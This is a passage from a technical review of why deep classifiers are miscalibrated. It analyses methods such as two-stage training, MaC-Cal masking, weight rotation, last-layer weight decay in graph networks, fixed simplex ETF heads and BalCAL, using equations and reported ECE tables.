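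An apparent benefit of two-stage training largely disappeared once the comparison network was trained on the same data with the same balance. The calibration experiments need similar controls for training time and scale.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

An experimenter could freeze the features and train both a copy of the old head and a new head of the same shape with random weights. Both would use the same optimizer settings and number of steps. If the old head stays overconfident while the new one is well calibrated, the new head's advantage comes from its random initialization, not from freezing the features. The old head may hardly change, though, because the gradient is close to zero on images it already classifies with high confidence.

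**Training to convergence.** The experimenter should therefore continue training well past the best validation loss while recording the ECE, weight norm and logit size. For a head with one linear layer, theory predicts that the starting point eventually stops mattering, so the new head's advantage over the old one is temporary. If the frozen features are linearly separable, Soudry and colleagues' theorem implies that both heads' weights approach the same direction and grow without limit. If the features are not separable, the loss is still convex, so both heads approach the same probabilities that minimize the loss.

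The three-layer heads in TST may not behave this way, because their loss is not convex. Even a single layer can converge very slowly. Hill and colleagues found that a retrained last layer had still not reached the maximum-margin direction after ten times the usual number of steps. Jordahn and Olmos allowed up to 40 epochs for the second stage, so an easy first check would be to measure the ECE at epoch 40. If it had risen back towards the level of joint training, early stopping would explain most of TST's benefit.

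Another new head could train on held-out images, which the extractor has never seen. The extractor learned to separate the original training images, so their features are unusually easy to separate, and any head trained on them tends to become overconfident, whether it trains jointly or alone. If a head trained to convergence on held-out images is well calibrated and one trained on the original images is not, the miscalibration comes from training both parts on the same images. The held-out set has to be large compared with the 640 features, or a linear head may fit it perfectly too. The jointly trained network should also train on these extra images, as in Hill and colleagues' design.

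The experimenter could also fit a temperature to both the old network and the retrained one, using the same code and held-out images. Berta and colleagues estimate refinement error as the loss after temperature scaling, and calibration error as the drop from the original loss. If the two networks have the same loss and ECE after scaling, the new head corrected only the overall scale of the logits. If the retrained network still has a lower loss, its head uses information in the frozen features that the old head did not.

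## Masking, rotating and regularizing the head

A retrained head differs from the old one in many ways at once. Other experiments make smaller changes by setting some of the head's weights to zero, rotating its rows, or relaxing the penalty on the rows' length. All these changes also alter the size of the logits, so they reveal little about the cause of miscalibration unless they have an effect that temperature scaling alone would not.

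*Class-wise and reduced calibration methods* (2022) derives the link to temperature for networks near neural collapse. In such a network, the size of the logits depends on two radii, one for the rows of the head and one for the features. Temperature scaling amounts to adjusting the first radius, though adjusting the second would give the same probabilities. Overconfidence may also differ between classes, and a separate correction for each class generally helped in the paper's experiments.

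### Masking weights at test time

Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking*, argue that miscalibration "primarily originates from the classifier itself", meaning the head, and call this classifier shift. In their account, the features settle late in training while the head keeps learning finer distinctions among them, which makes it less sensitive to images near the boundary between two classes. The same group developed BalCAL, which balances an ordinary head against a fixed one.

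In their first test, masked inference, they kept the trained features fixed and set a random subset of the head's weights to zero each time the network classified an image. The confidences no longer clustered near 1. Masking more weights lowered confidence further but also reduced accuracy.

A temperature would have had much the same effect. Suppose the mask keeps each weight with probability q. Each term in the sum w_k · z then survives with probability q, so the average masked logit is

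q × (w_k · z)

Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, normally divides by the share kept, q, to cancel this shrinkage. The equations of Ni and colleagues don't include this division, so keeping a share q of the weights acts, on average, like a temperature of 1/q. For example, masking half of the weights halves the average logits, as T = 2 does.

The mask also adds noise whose size relative to the average logit is proportional to √((1 − q)/q), so the relative noise is nine times larger at q = 0.1 than at q = 0.9. This noise can change which class has the largest logit, which explains the loss of accuracy. Masked inference is therefore roughly temperature scaling with added noise that can change the predicted class.

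The test also does not isolate the head as the source of miscalibration. Setting each feature in z to zero with probability 1 − q, while leaving W unchanged, shrinks the average logits by the same factor, so the same reasoning would place the source in the features.

### Retraining under masks

To recover the lost accuracy, Ni and colleagues retrain the head while masking it. Their full method, MaC-Cal, is a form of two-stage training (TST) in which the new head has two layers with a narrow layer between them. During the second stage, random masks zero some of the head's weights, and each update changes only the unmasked weights.

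The comparison with temperature is less simple here because the head adapts to the masks during training. If the finished network uses all its weights, its logits will be about 1/q times as large as the average logits during training, which raises confidence. If it keeps one final mask, this increase doesn't occur. Ni and colleagues describe the finished network as deterministic, which is consistent with both possibilities.

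MaC-Cal adjusts q after every epoch, starting from 0.5:

new q = old q + clip(confidence − γ × accuracy)

Both averages come from the training images. Accuracy is higher on those images than on new ones, so the engineer multiplies it by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The clip limits each change in q to 0.1 at first and to 0.001 by the end. If the confidence is 95%, the accuracy 98% and γ = 0.9, the difference is 0.95 − 0.882 = 0.068, and q rises to 0.568. q stops changing when training confidence equals γ times training accuracy, so γ replaces the held-out images used in temperature scaling.

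As printed, the rule keeps more weights when the network is overconfident, which would raise confidence further in masked inference. The rule makes sense if the finished network uses all its weights, because a larger q then means a smaller jump in the logits after training. It would also make sense if q were the share of weights removed, and the paper sometimes calls q the sparsity.

Ni and colleagues added the parts of MaC-Cal one at a time. The starting ECEs match those of their DenseNet-121, a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones:

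| Parts so far | CIFAR-10, ECE | CIFAR-100, ECE | CIFAR-100, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 3.68% | 16.04% | 78.03% |
| Masked retraining | 3.45% | 13.11% | 77.80% |
| Updates restricted to kept weights | 1.96% | 2.94% | 76.15% |
| Two-layer head | 1.96% | 2.22% | 77.95% |
| Adaptive q | 1.44% | 1.81% | 77.24% |
| Adaptive q with a shrinking limit | 1.05% | 1.73% | 77.88% |

Masked retraining alone removed less than a fifth of the error on CIFAR-100. By far the largest gain came from restricting the updates. This is puzzling because a weight that the mask has set to zero doesn't affect the loss, so its gradient is already zero and the restriction should change nothing. The code must do something that isn't in the equations. It may write the zeros into the stored weights, so that masked weights have to grow again from zero. This would keep the norms of the head's rows small,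 and it is also consistent with the small loss of accuracy.

### How well MaC-Cal works

Ni and colleagues trained four networks on each CIFAR dataset and one on Tiny-ImageNet. The CIFAR figures below are averages over the four:

| Dataset | Joint training | TST | V-TST | Focal loss | MaC-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.97% | 4.28% | 4.34% | 2.05% | 1.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.00% | 12.35% | 8.14% | 5.26% | 2.26% |
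| Tiny-ImageNet | 5.53% | 5.21% | 7.20% | 1.99% | 1.30% |

In each of the nine pairings of network and dataset, MaC-Cal had the lowest ECE of the methods compared, although each result comes from a single random seed.

In the TST column, the second stage added 40 epochs of stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1, while Jordahn and Olmos's new heads were best after about one epoch at a much lower rate. With the longer schedule, TST raised the ECE of all four networks on CIFAR-10 and cut the CIFAR-100 average by only 18%. These results would make sense if most of TST's benefit came from stopping early, but differences in the optimizer and weight decay could also explain them. MaC-Cal kept its low ECE on the same schedule, so its masks probably keep the logits small in a way that doesn't depend on stopping early.

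The comparison doesn't include temperature scaling, the obvious alternative to MaC-Cal. But Ni and colleagues trained their networks with Mukhoti and colleagues' code, so the two papers' results can be roughly compared. After temperature scaling, Mukhoti and colleagues' ResNet-50 had an ECE of 1.35% on CIFAR-10 and 3.42% on CIFAR-100. With MaC-Cal, Ni and colleagues' ResNet-50 had 0.92% and 2.90%. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number after training, therefore seems able to achieve most of MaC-Cal's improvement.

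Another result fits this reading. Ni and colleagues measured how often a familiar test image scores higher than one from an unfamiliar dataset. MaC-Cal raised this figure only from 88.1% to 88.9% for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and from 78.7% to 79.1% for those trained on CIFAR-100. MaC-Cal changed the networks' confidence a great deal but barely improved how well they separate the two kinds of image.

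They also tested the networks on CIFAR images with added blur, noise, compression artifacts and lighting changes. They report that MaC-Cal kept a relatively low ECE even under severe corruption, but show these results only in a plot.

MaC-Cal is also meant to correct underconfidence. Heavy use of mixup, which trains a network on blended images and labels, can make the network underconfident. Ni and colleagues used mixup only in the first stage, then trained the masked head on ordinary images. Average ECE fell from 2.40% to 1.10% on CIFAR-10 and from 4.86% to 3.29% on CIFAR-100.

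This suggests that features learned with mixup can support better-calibrated confidence than the original head gives. But masking may not explain the improvement. A head trained on blended labels learns to make less confident predictions, and any new head trained on ordinary labels would tend to be more confident. Combining mixup with TST, which retrains the head without masks, would have tested this, but Ni and colleagues left TST out of these combinations because it works on the head in a similar way to their method.

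### Rotating the class vectors

In *Tilt and Average*, Cho and Youn (2024) adjust the angles between the head's rows and the features without retraining any part of the network. They rotate the rows of a trained head by a chosen angle θ in random directions, then average several rotated copies to get the final weights.

Consider one row w at an angle φ to the features z. The rotation moves w towards a random unit vector u at a right angle to it. The cosine between the rotated row and z is then

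cos θ × cos φ + sin θ × (u · z / ‖z‖)

In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given vector, so the second term is usually small. With the 2,048 features of a standard ResNet-50, u · z / ‖z‖ is typically no larger than about 0.02. With the 64 features of a ResNet-110 for CIFAR, it can be around 0.13. When the term is negligible, the rotation multiplies every cosine by cos θ, which is the same as applying a temperature of 1/cos θ. For example, a rotation of 60 degrees halves all the logits, so if two classes have logits of 6 and 2, the confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.88.

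Averaging many rotated copies removes most of the remaining noise, because the random vectors u cancel. The average approaches cos θ × w, which points in the same direction as w but is shorter. So although the method rotates each copy, it mostly changes the length of w. Cho and Youn found a weaker effect when the features had few dimensions, as expected from the formula.

They also report that tilting improves calibration further when combined with recalibration methods such as temperature scaling. A pure change of scale couldn't do this, because the fitted temperature would absorb it. The extra gain must come from something else, perhaps small differences between the rows that survive averaging. If so, the gain shows that a head can benefit from more than one global correction, but it doesn't show that wrong angles caused the original error.

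### Underconfident graph networks

Tilting can only lower confidence, because cos θ is never above 1. Masked inference also tends to lower it, as does almost any damage to a head. In an overconfident network, damage can therefore be mistaken for a fix. An underconfident network is a better test, because a change that only lowers confidence makes its calibration worse.

Graph neural networks are often underconfident. They classify the nodes of a network, such as research papers linked by citations, and each layer mixes a node's features with those of its neighbours. This mixing is called message passing. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer*, blame the weight decay on the last layer. Their theorem follows from a single step of gradient descent with learning rate η and weight decay λ:

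new w_k = (1 − ηλ) w_k − η (p_k − y_k) z

The first term shrinks every row by the same factor. In the next prediction, it acts like a temperature of

τ = 1 / (1 − ηλ)

which is always above 1 and so lowers confidence. The second term is the usual cross-entropy update.

Each step has a tiny effect. With their settings for Cora, a network of 2,708 papers in seven subject areas, η is 0.015 and λ is 0.0005, so τ is 1.0000075. Even 1,000 steps would shrink the weights by less than 1%. They also trained with Adam, which rescales the updates, so the formula is only approximate. The theorem predicts the right direction, but it can't by itself explain confidence that is more than ten points too low.

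A second result is more useful because it concerns the end of training. Huang and colleagues proved that, with fixed features, lowering λ never makes the best head shorter or brings its rows closer together on average. The proof compares the best heads for two values of λ. Each head has the lower penalized loss under its own λ, and adding the two inequalities shows that the head with the larger λ can't be longer.

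As a small example of the effect, suppose the gap between two logits is a single weight w, and training minimizes log(1 + e^(−w)) + λw²/2. With λ = 0.1, the best w is 1.63 and the confidence is 0.84. With λ = 0.01, the best w is 3.36 and the confidence is 0.97. Cutting λ to a tenth only roughly doubles the weight, because the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the confidence rises.

When Huang and colleagues reduced weight decay on the last layer for four citation networks, the underconfident predictions became more confident. Guo and colleagues had found that less weight decay worsened the calibration of an overconfident image classifier. Reducing decay can therefore help or harm calibration, depending on whether the network starts out underconfident or overconfident. This is good evidence that decay acts on the scale of the logits, and it counts against the idea that a head trained with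 cross-entropy always ends up overconfident. The final scale depends on the balance between the loss, which makes the weights larger, and the penalty, which makes them smaller.

### Final-layer and global weight decay

Huang and colleagues conclude that the influence of weight decay on calibration "essentially originates from the final layer". On Cora, changing the weight decay of every layer improved calibration far less than changing only that of the last layer, and it lowered accuracy. They plot the ECEs and accuracies for both but don't give the numerical values.

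The conclusion is hard to square with the exchange of scale between layers. Their main networks have two layers. Let λ_W be the decay on the head and λ_V the decay on the layer before it, whose weights are V. If that layer ends in a ReLU, the best split of scale between W and V brings the total penalty down to

√(λ_W λ_V) × ‖W‖ × ‖V‖

Apart from any added constants, only the product of the two decays affects a fully trained network's predictions. For Cora, Huang and colleagues lowered λ_W to 0.0001 and kept λ_V at 0.0005, but setting both to 0.00022 would give the same predictions after full training. The difference they saw must therefore come from how training proceeds, when it stops or which values they tried, so it doesn't show that the head's own length is what matters.

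Their complete method, SCAR, adds a second step after training, which moves each node's features z slightly towards the head's row for the predicted class. These are the results for a graph convolutional network (GCN) with 20 labelled nodes per class:

| Dataset | Raw ECE | Temperature scaling | SCAR | Last-layer decay in SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 13.47% | 4.88% | 3.35% | 0.0001 |
| Citeseer | 12.48% | 6.41% | 3.43% | 0.00045 |
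| Pubmed | 5.86% | 5.41% | 3.81% | 0.0004 |
| CoraFull | 19.86% | 10.31% | 6.96% | 0.000002 |

Accuracy hardly changed on the first three datasets (on Cora it went from 81.5% to 82.0%) and rose by two points on CoraFull. On Cora, a single temperature removed 64% of the calibration error and SCAR removed 75%, so a large part of the underconfidence again came from the overall scale of the logits. Temperature scaling removed much less of the error on Pubmed.

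The last column gives reason to doubt the Citeseer result, because the decay there fell by only 10%, from 0.0005 to 0.00045. That seems far too little to remove much of a 12-point error.

Either half of SCAR can remove most of the calibration error on its own. On Cora, a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, had a raw ECE of 15.58%. Lowering the decay, which changes how the head trains, and moving the features, which leaves the head as it is, each brought the ECE to between 3.6% and 4.2%. Using both brought it to 3.52%. As with feature clipping in overconfident networks, fixing miscalibration through the features or the head doesn't rule out the other as a source of it.

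Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Moderate Message Passing Improves Calibration*, offer a rival explanation that attributes more of the miscalibration to the features. They found that networks with few layers may be underconfident, while networks that pass messages extensively tend to be overconfident. Extensive message passing is common in deep networks and in those with many labelled nodes. They attribute the overconfidence partly to over-smoothing, in which repeated message passing makes the features of different nodes too similar.

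Huang and colleagues' measurements only partly fit this account. With 60 labelled nodes per class instead of 20, the GCN's raw ECE fell from 13.5% to 9.4% on Cora, as expected if more labels make an underconfident network more confident. But on CoraFull it rose from 19.9% to 23.4%. They also tested GCNII, a deep graph network designed to resist over-smoothing. Its ECE on Cora was 35.5%, and SCAR, which works by raising confidence, cut it to 9.8%, so GCNII must have been underconfident despite its depth. Over-smoothing may still explain why other deep graph networks are overconfident. If so, the amount of message passing matters as well as the weight decay on the last layer.

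## Fixed heads with simplex geometry

Masking, rotation and weight decay all alter a learned head. Choosing the head's weights in advance and training only the feature extractor tests more directly whether training the head causes miscalibration. Researchers usually arrange the rows of the fixed W as a simplex equiangular tight frame (ETF), because ordinary training often ends near that arrangement.

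### Building a simplex ETF

A simplex ETF is a set of K vectors of equal length, with the same, largest possible angle between every pair. If K unit vectors all have cosine c with one another, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. This can't be negative, so c can't be lower than −1/(K − 1). A simplex ETF reaches this limit, so its vectors add up to zero.

The vectors are the columns of the matrix

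M = β √(K/(K − 1)) U (I − (1/K) 1 1ᵀ)

where I is the K-by-K identity matrix, 1 is a column of K ones, and β is the length of each vector. U has K perpendicular columns of length 1 and places the vectors in the feature space. Each column of M serves as the row w_k of one class.

For K = 3, start with the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Subtracting their average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), turns the first into (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which has length 0.816. Multiplying by √(3/2) restores the length to 1, so for β = 1 the three vectors are

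(0.816, −0.408, −0.408), (−0.408, 0.816, −0.408), (−0.408, −0.408, 0.816)

With three classes, each pair of class vectors has a cosine of −1/2, an angle of 120 degrees, so the vectors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. With four, they point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The angle shrinks towards 90 degrees as the number of classes grows. It is 96.4 degrees for ten classes and 90.6 for a hundred.

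### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that networks tend towards this geometry without any instruction to do so. They trained three types of convolutional network on seven image datasets with equally common classes, and continued long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. Four things happened during this late phase:

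1. The features of each class converged to the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, converged to a simplex ETF.
3. The rows of the head converged to the same simplex ETF, apart from a common scale.
4. The network came to choose the class whose mean was nearest to the features.

If training always leads to the same head, apart from rotation and scale, there seems to be little reason to learn it. The rotation shouldn't matter much, because a deep extractor can learn to align its features with the rows, whatever their directions. But the scale matters for calibration, and neural collapse doesn't determine it. A head with rows of length 1 and one with rows of length 100 can have the same geometry.

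Neural collapse describes the features of training images, but a test image's features can lie between two class means or close to the wrong one. Networks may also remain far from collapse after training of the usual length, as Hill and colleagues found.

### How row length limits confidence

Suppose the features z have length r and point in the same direction as the row of the correct class. The correct logit is then rβ. Every other row has a cosine of −1/(K − 1) with z, so every other logit is −rβ/(K − 1). The gap between them is

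gap = rβK/(K − 1)

and the confidence is

1 / (1 + (K − 1) e^(−gap))

This is also the highest confidence the head can give any features of length r or less. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) proved in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* that, with a fixed ETF head and a limit on feature length, cross-entropy is lowest when every feature vector has the maximum length and points along its class's row. This holds however unequal the class sizes are.

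With r = 1, the highest possible confidences are:

| Number of classes | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.2% | 96.6% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 2.7% | 61.2% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.0% | almost 100% |

The same β can therefore make a network overconfident with ten classes and underconfident with a thousand. For ten classes, a β of about 4.2 caps confidence at 92%, a typical accuracy on CIFAR-10.

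These ceilings depend on r as well as β, so fixing W alone doesn't fix the scale of the logits. An experimenter also has to normalize the features or limit their length in some other way.

### Earlier experiments with fixed heads

Before anyone had described neural collapse, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018) fixed the head in *Fix your classifier* to save memory and computation. They gave the head perpendicular rows of length 1, normalized the features, and multiplied the head's output by a single learned scale α. They still trained a bias for each class.

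A head with perpendicular rows of length 1 gives the same softmax probabilities as a simplex ETF head with slightly shorter rows. Subtracting the average row from every row shifts all the logits by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The resulting rows form a simplex ETF and have a length of 0.95 for ten classes.

Fixing the head hardly changed accuracy in image classification. A ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 reached 93.14% with the fixed head and 93.03% with a learned one, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet reached 75.3% with both. But in language modelling, a random fixed head did poorly, and even one built from pretrained word vectors was worse than a learned head. Hoffer and colleagues suspected that the head needs to reflect similarities between words, which a head with perpendicular rows can't do.

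The most informative result for calibration is that α grew roughly as the logarithm of training time, despite weight decay. Soudry and colleagues had proved the same kind of growth for the weights of logistic regression. With the lengths of both W and z fixed, α was the main way left to scale up the logits. Its growth supports the view that cross-entropy acts on the overall scale of the logits, whichever part of the network sets it.

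Accuracy did not indicate the right scale. On CIFAR-10, Hoffer and colleagues also tried constant values of α and found similar validation accuracy for α = 1 and α = 10, although the highest possible confidence, ignoring the added constants, is 24% for α = 1 and 99.98% for α = 10.

On unbalanced data, the learned rows for rare classes can merge, which is called minority collapse. Yang and colleagues used fixed ETF heads, whose rows can't merge, so the extractor keeps receiving different gradients for different rare classes. With ordinary cross-entropy, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 77.6% to 79.5% at an imbalance factor of 50 but fell from 66.8% to 60.4% at a factor of 200. The theorem assumes the features can take any value within the length limit, but a real extractor with few examples of a class can't produce arbitrary features.

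They therefore replaced cross-entropy with a squared loss that only pulls features towards the correct row:

(w_c · z − rβ)² / (2rβ)

Here c is the correct class. At a factor of 200, accuracy was 71.9% with this loss, compared with 67.3% for a learned head with cross-entropy. On ImageNet-LT, the advantage was 7.2 points after 90 epochs but only 0.4 points after 180, so much of it came from faster learning. The loss reaches zero at a finite logit, so increasing the scale beyond that point doesn't lower it further. But the confidence at that point still depends on the engineer's choice of r and β.

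A head fixed in arbitrary directions can also slow training, because the extractor first has to turn its features towards them. In *Guiding Neural Collapse*, Markou, Ajanthan and Gould (2024) instead recompute the head at every step. They take a running average of each class's features and find the rotation U that brings the simplex ETF closest to those averages. A penalty keeps U close to its previous value, so that the head doesn't jump between equally good solutions.

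These are their median test accuracies over five runs of 200 epochs:

| Network and dataset | Learned head | Fixed ETF | Nearest ETF |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 72.5% | 91.0% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 51.3% | 48.0% | 50.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 60.0% | 61.5% | 65.4% |

All five runs of the fixed head used the same rotation, yet its accuracy with VGG13 ranged from 57% to 91% depending on the random seed.

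The experiments focused on accuracy and convergence speed, but their settings imply poor calibration on ImageNet. Markou and colleagues normalized both the features and the head's rows, then multiplied the logits by 5. With 1,000 classes, even a feature vector perfectly aligned with its class's row gets only 13% confidence, so a network that is right 65% of the time would be underconfident by about 50 percentage points. The most accurate head in this comparison would therefore need its logits rescaled before its probabilities were usable.

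*Leveraging Intermediate Neural Collapse with Simplex ETFs for Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, 2024) fixed the final layer of a small ViT and all the fully connected layers inside its transformer blocks. This reduced the number of trainable parameters from 9.5 million to 3.2 million, and accuracy on FashionMNIST was 89.78%, compared with 89.80% for the ordinary network. Experiments can therefore leave the head untrained even when it is defined to include more than the last layer.

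### A fixed head on its own

In their work on BalCAL, Ni and colleagues measured the calibration of fixed ETF heads directly. They trained Wide ResNets with β = 1, with β = K, and with a β that they adjusted after every epoch. In each cell below, the number before the arrow is the raw ECE and the number after it is the calibrated ECE:

| Head | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 6.38% → 1.12% | 21.63% → 3.10% | 3.32% → 0.72% |
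| Fixed, β = 1 | 66.91% → 0.77% | 68.96% → 6.31% | 70.76% → 1.27% |
| Fixed, β = K | 7.85% → 1.81% | 28.15% → 5.32% | 3.86% → 1.00% |
| Fixed, adjusted β | 0.87% → 0.87% | 5.78% → 5.78% | 0.80% → 0.92% |

The fixed heads were slightly more accurate than the learned one on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, for example, accuracy was 91.99% with β = 1, 92.15% with β = K and 91.33% with the learned head.

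Ni and colleagues don't include feature normalization in their equations, but their results suggest that they used it. When every prediction is underconfident, the ECE equals accuracy minus mean confidence. With β = 1, the mean confidence on CIFAR-10 was therefore 91.99 − 66.91 = 25.1%, and the same calculation gives 25.1% on SVHN. The highest possible confidence with ten classes and features of length 1 is 25.2%. Without a length limit, training with cross-entropy would have made the features longer and the confidence higher. CIFAR-100 fits less well, since the implied mean confidence is 3.3% and the maximum for features of length 1 is 2.7%. Features of length 1.2 would explain the difference.

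The large errors at β = 1 therefore come almost entirely from the choice of scale. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling removed nearly all of the 67 points and left an ECE of 0.77%, slightly lower than the learned head's, though the difference is too small to mean much. This low ECE doesn't show that the confidence is informative. A mean confidence so close to the ceiling implies that most test images had almost the same confidence, and the constant-confidence trick also gives a low ECE. The cross-entropy on test images would help to determine whether the confidence is informative.

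The row with adjusted β shows how much tuning a single number can improve calibration. After each epoch, Ni and colleagues set β so that mean confidence on the training images equalled δ times the accuracy on them, with δ slightly below 1. Fitting a temperature afterwards changed the ECE by at most 0.12 points. MaC-Cal sets its masks by the same kind of rule.

On CIFAR-100, however, all three fixed heads had a calibrated ECE above 5%, compared with 3.10% for the learned head. Incorrectly scaled logits can't explain this gap, because temperature scaling corrects for them.

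One possible cause is that the fixed geometry sets the same angle between every pair of classes, while CIFAR-100 includes five kinds of tree and other groups of similar classes. A learned head can place the rows for oak and maple close together. Suppose their cosine is 0.5, the rows and features have length 1, and the scale is 5. Features that point along the oak row then make oak about 12 times as probable as maple. With a simplex ETF for 100 classes, oak would be about 156 times as probable. A learned head can encode some of the uncertainty between similar classes in its weights, but with a fixed head all of it has to come from the features.

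The features may also be worse. Temperature scaling cancels β, and every simplex ETF has the same geometry, so differences in calibrated ECE between the fixed heads must come from the features or from chance. β does affect what the extractor learns. With β = 1, the loss keeps falling until the features align completely with their rows. With β = K on CIFAR-100, an image already gets 99.9% confidence when its logit gap is 11% of the maximum, so aligning the features further barely lowers the loss. Stronger alignment went with a lower calibrated ECE on CIFAR-10 but a higher one on CIFAR-100, so there is no clear rule for how much alignment is best.

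### BalCAL

Ni and colleagues concluded that a fixed head works better alongside a learned head than in place of one. In BalCAL, one extractor feeds both heads. The learned head turns z into probabilities p_learned. Because the two heads may need features in different directions, a trainable module called an adapter maps z to a new vector z′ of the same size, and the fixed ETF head turns z′ into probabilities p_fixed.

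Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two cross-entropy losses:

γ × loss of learned head + (1 − γ) × loss of fixed head

The network's final probabilities use the same weights:

p = γ p_learned + (1 − γ) p_fixed

Here γ is a mixing weight, unlike the γ in focal loss or MaC-Cal, and it starts at 0.5. After each epoch, a binary search finds the γ at which the mixture's mean confidence on the training images equals δ times its accuracy. Ni and colleagues recommend a δ between 0.91 and 0.99.

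For an overconfident network, BalCAL sets β = 1, which makes the fixed head cautious. If the learned head gives a class 99% and the fixed head gives it 25%, a γ of 0.9 produces a confidence of 92%. For an underconfident network, BalCAL sets β = K so that the fixed head raises the confidence. In tests on networks trained with strong mixup, BalCAL cut the ECE on CIFAR-10 from 12.50% to 1.37% at the strongest mixup setting, with almost no change in accuracy.

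These are the results for the Wide ResNets that normally tend towards overconfidence. The figures for a fixed γ come from a test in which Ni and colleagues kept the mixing weight constant both in training and in the final mixture:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads, no adapter | 1.72% | 9.34% | 0.90% |
| Two heads and adapter, fixed γ | 1.14% | 4.94% | 0.44% |
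| BalCAL | 0.76% | 4.21% | 0.24% |
| BalCAL, then temperature scaling | 0.69% | 3.97% | 0.59% |

BalCAL had a lower raw ECE than a single fixed head with adjusted β, though on CIFAR-10 the difference of 0.11 points is smaller than the reported spread of 0.26 points. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary network with a fitted temperature did better than BalCAL, whether or not BalCAL also had a temperature. The second head therefore has no general advantage over fitting a temperature after training.

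The adapter seems to matter more than the adjustment of γ, especially on CIFAR-100. It also makes it less clear that the second head is fixed. The head is usually defined as the last layer, which makes the adapter part of the extractor. But if the adapter is linear, it multiplies z by a trainable matrix before M does, and the two matrices together can produce the same probabilities as any ordinary linear head. Fixing M then restricts nothing unless something limits the length of z′.

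The test with a fixed γ suggests that z′ may be longer than 1. Ni and colleagues give γ = 0.5 as an example. At that value, a second head whose confidence cannot exceed 25% would keep the mixture's confidence below 63% on CIFAR-10, and the ECE would be close to 30% rather than 1.14%. Either they used a much larger γ in the final mixture, or the second head was far more confident than the fixed head they tested alone.

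BalCAL also changes the features, because both losses train the extractor. On Tiny-ImageNet, it cut the ECE of a ResNet-50 from 4.38% to 1.40% and raised its accuracy from 60.53% to 65.22%. For a ResNet-101, the ECE fell from 2.50% to 1.35% and the accuracy rose from 62.05% to 66.90%. Mixing in a less confident head's predictions wouldn't normally correct so many predictions, so better features probably account for much of the gain in accuracy and perhaps for some of the gain in calibration.

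The results with focal loss also suggest that calibration depends on more than the mixing step. On CIFAR-100, the ECE was 14.26% with focal loss alone, 4.21% with BalCAL alone, and 1.16% with both. On SVHN, adding BalCAL to focal loss raised the ECE from 1.24% to 1.70%.

To measure how much the second head contributes at test time, an experimenter could mix the output of a trained BalCAL network's learned head with equal probabilities for all classes, choosing the mixing weight on held-out images. If the ECE were as low as BalCAL's, the second head's geometry would affect calibration only by shaping the features during training, if at all.

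### Overconfidence without a trained head

The single fixed heads provide clearer evidence about causes than BalCAL does, because they are not trained at all. With β = K, the CIFAR-100 network with a fixed head had a raw ECE of 28.15%, compared with 21.63% for the network with a learned head. A network can therefore be severely miscalibrated even when its head is untrained and has the symmetrical geometry that networks approach in neural collapse.

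This doesn't rule out the head as a source of miscalibration in ordinary networks. Ni and colleagues chose a β of 100 for CIFAR-100, so the excess scale was there from the start. In an ordinary network, the scale has to grow during training, and the rows of W may well contribute to that growth. The fixed-head experiments show that a badly scaled head is enough to cause miscalibration, but not how an ordinary head becomes badly scaled.

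When the head's rows are fixed and equally long and the features all have length 1, only the direction of z differs between images, which narrows down where errors other than scale can come from. A misclassified image gets high confidence because the extractor has placed it close to the wrong row. Changing β would change how high that confidence is, but not which images lie near the wrong rows.

The calibrated ECE of 5% to 6% on CIFAR-100 could still come from poor learned features or from a simplex ETF that suits those classes badly. Training an ordinary linear head on the fixed-head network's frozen features, then fitting a temperature, could separate these causes. A fall in ECE towards the jointly trained network's 3.10% would point to the fixed rows. If neither ECE nor cross-entropy improved, the features would be the more likely source.

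## Evidence that the features are at fault

Networks with an untrained, fixed head can still be badly calibrated, so some of the fault may lie in the features the head receives. The strongest case for this comes from Wang and Zhang, who attached a new linear head to the frozen output of one layer at a time, trained every head in the same way and fitted a temperature to each. The temperature corrects the overall scale of the logits, so differences between layers in the remaining error (the calibrated ECE) should come mainly from the features.

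### A new head on every layer

Wang and Zhang trained several networks on CIFAR-100, including VGG-11, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, with 19 strengths of weight decay between 0.00005 and 0.0005. At each chosen layer, they flattened the output into a vector, trained a linear probe on it for 10 epochs and fitted a temperature on held-out images.

The probes became more accurate with depth, but their calibrated ECE was high in the lowest layers, fell through the middle of the network and rose sharply in the last few layers. In ResNet-18, moving the probe from layer 15 to layer 17, the last layer before the head, raised accuracy by only 0.14 percentage points on average and made the calibrated ECE considerably worse. The top layers also worsened the calibrated ECE on CIFAR-10, but by less.

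The probes also help show where in the network weight decay affects calibration. Increasing the decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 raised the calibrated ECE of the complete ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 from 2.61% to 4.60%, even though more decay lowers the raw ECE up to a point. But probes at each network's best layer had almost the same calibrated ECE regardless of weight decay, and the networks differed mainly in their top layers.

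A new head on the final features, with its own fitted temperature, was worse calibrated than a new head on the features two layers earlier, which was almost as accurate. This is strong evidence that the original head is not the only source of the miscalibration.

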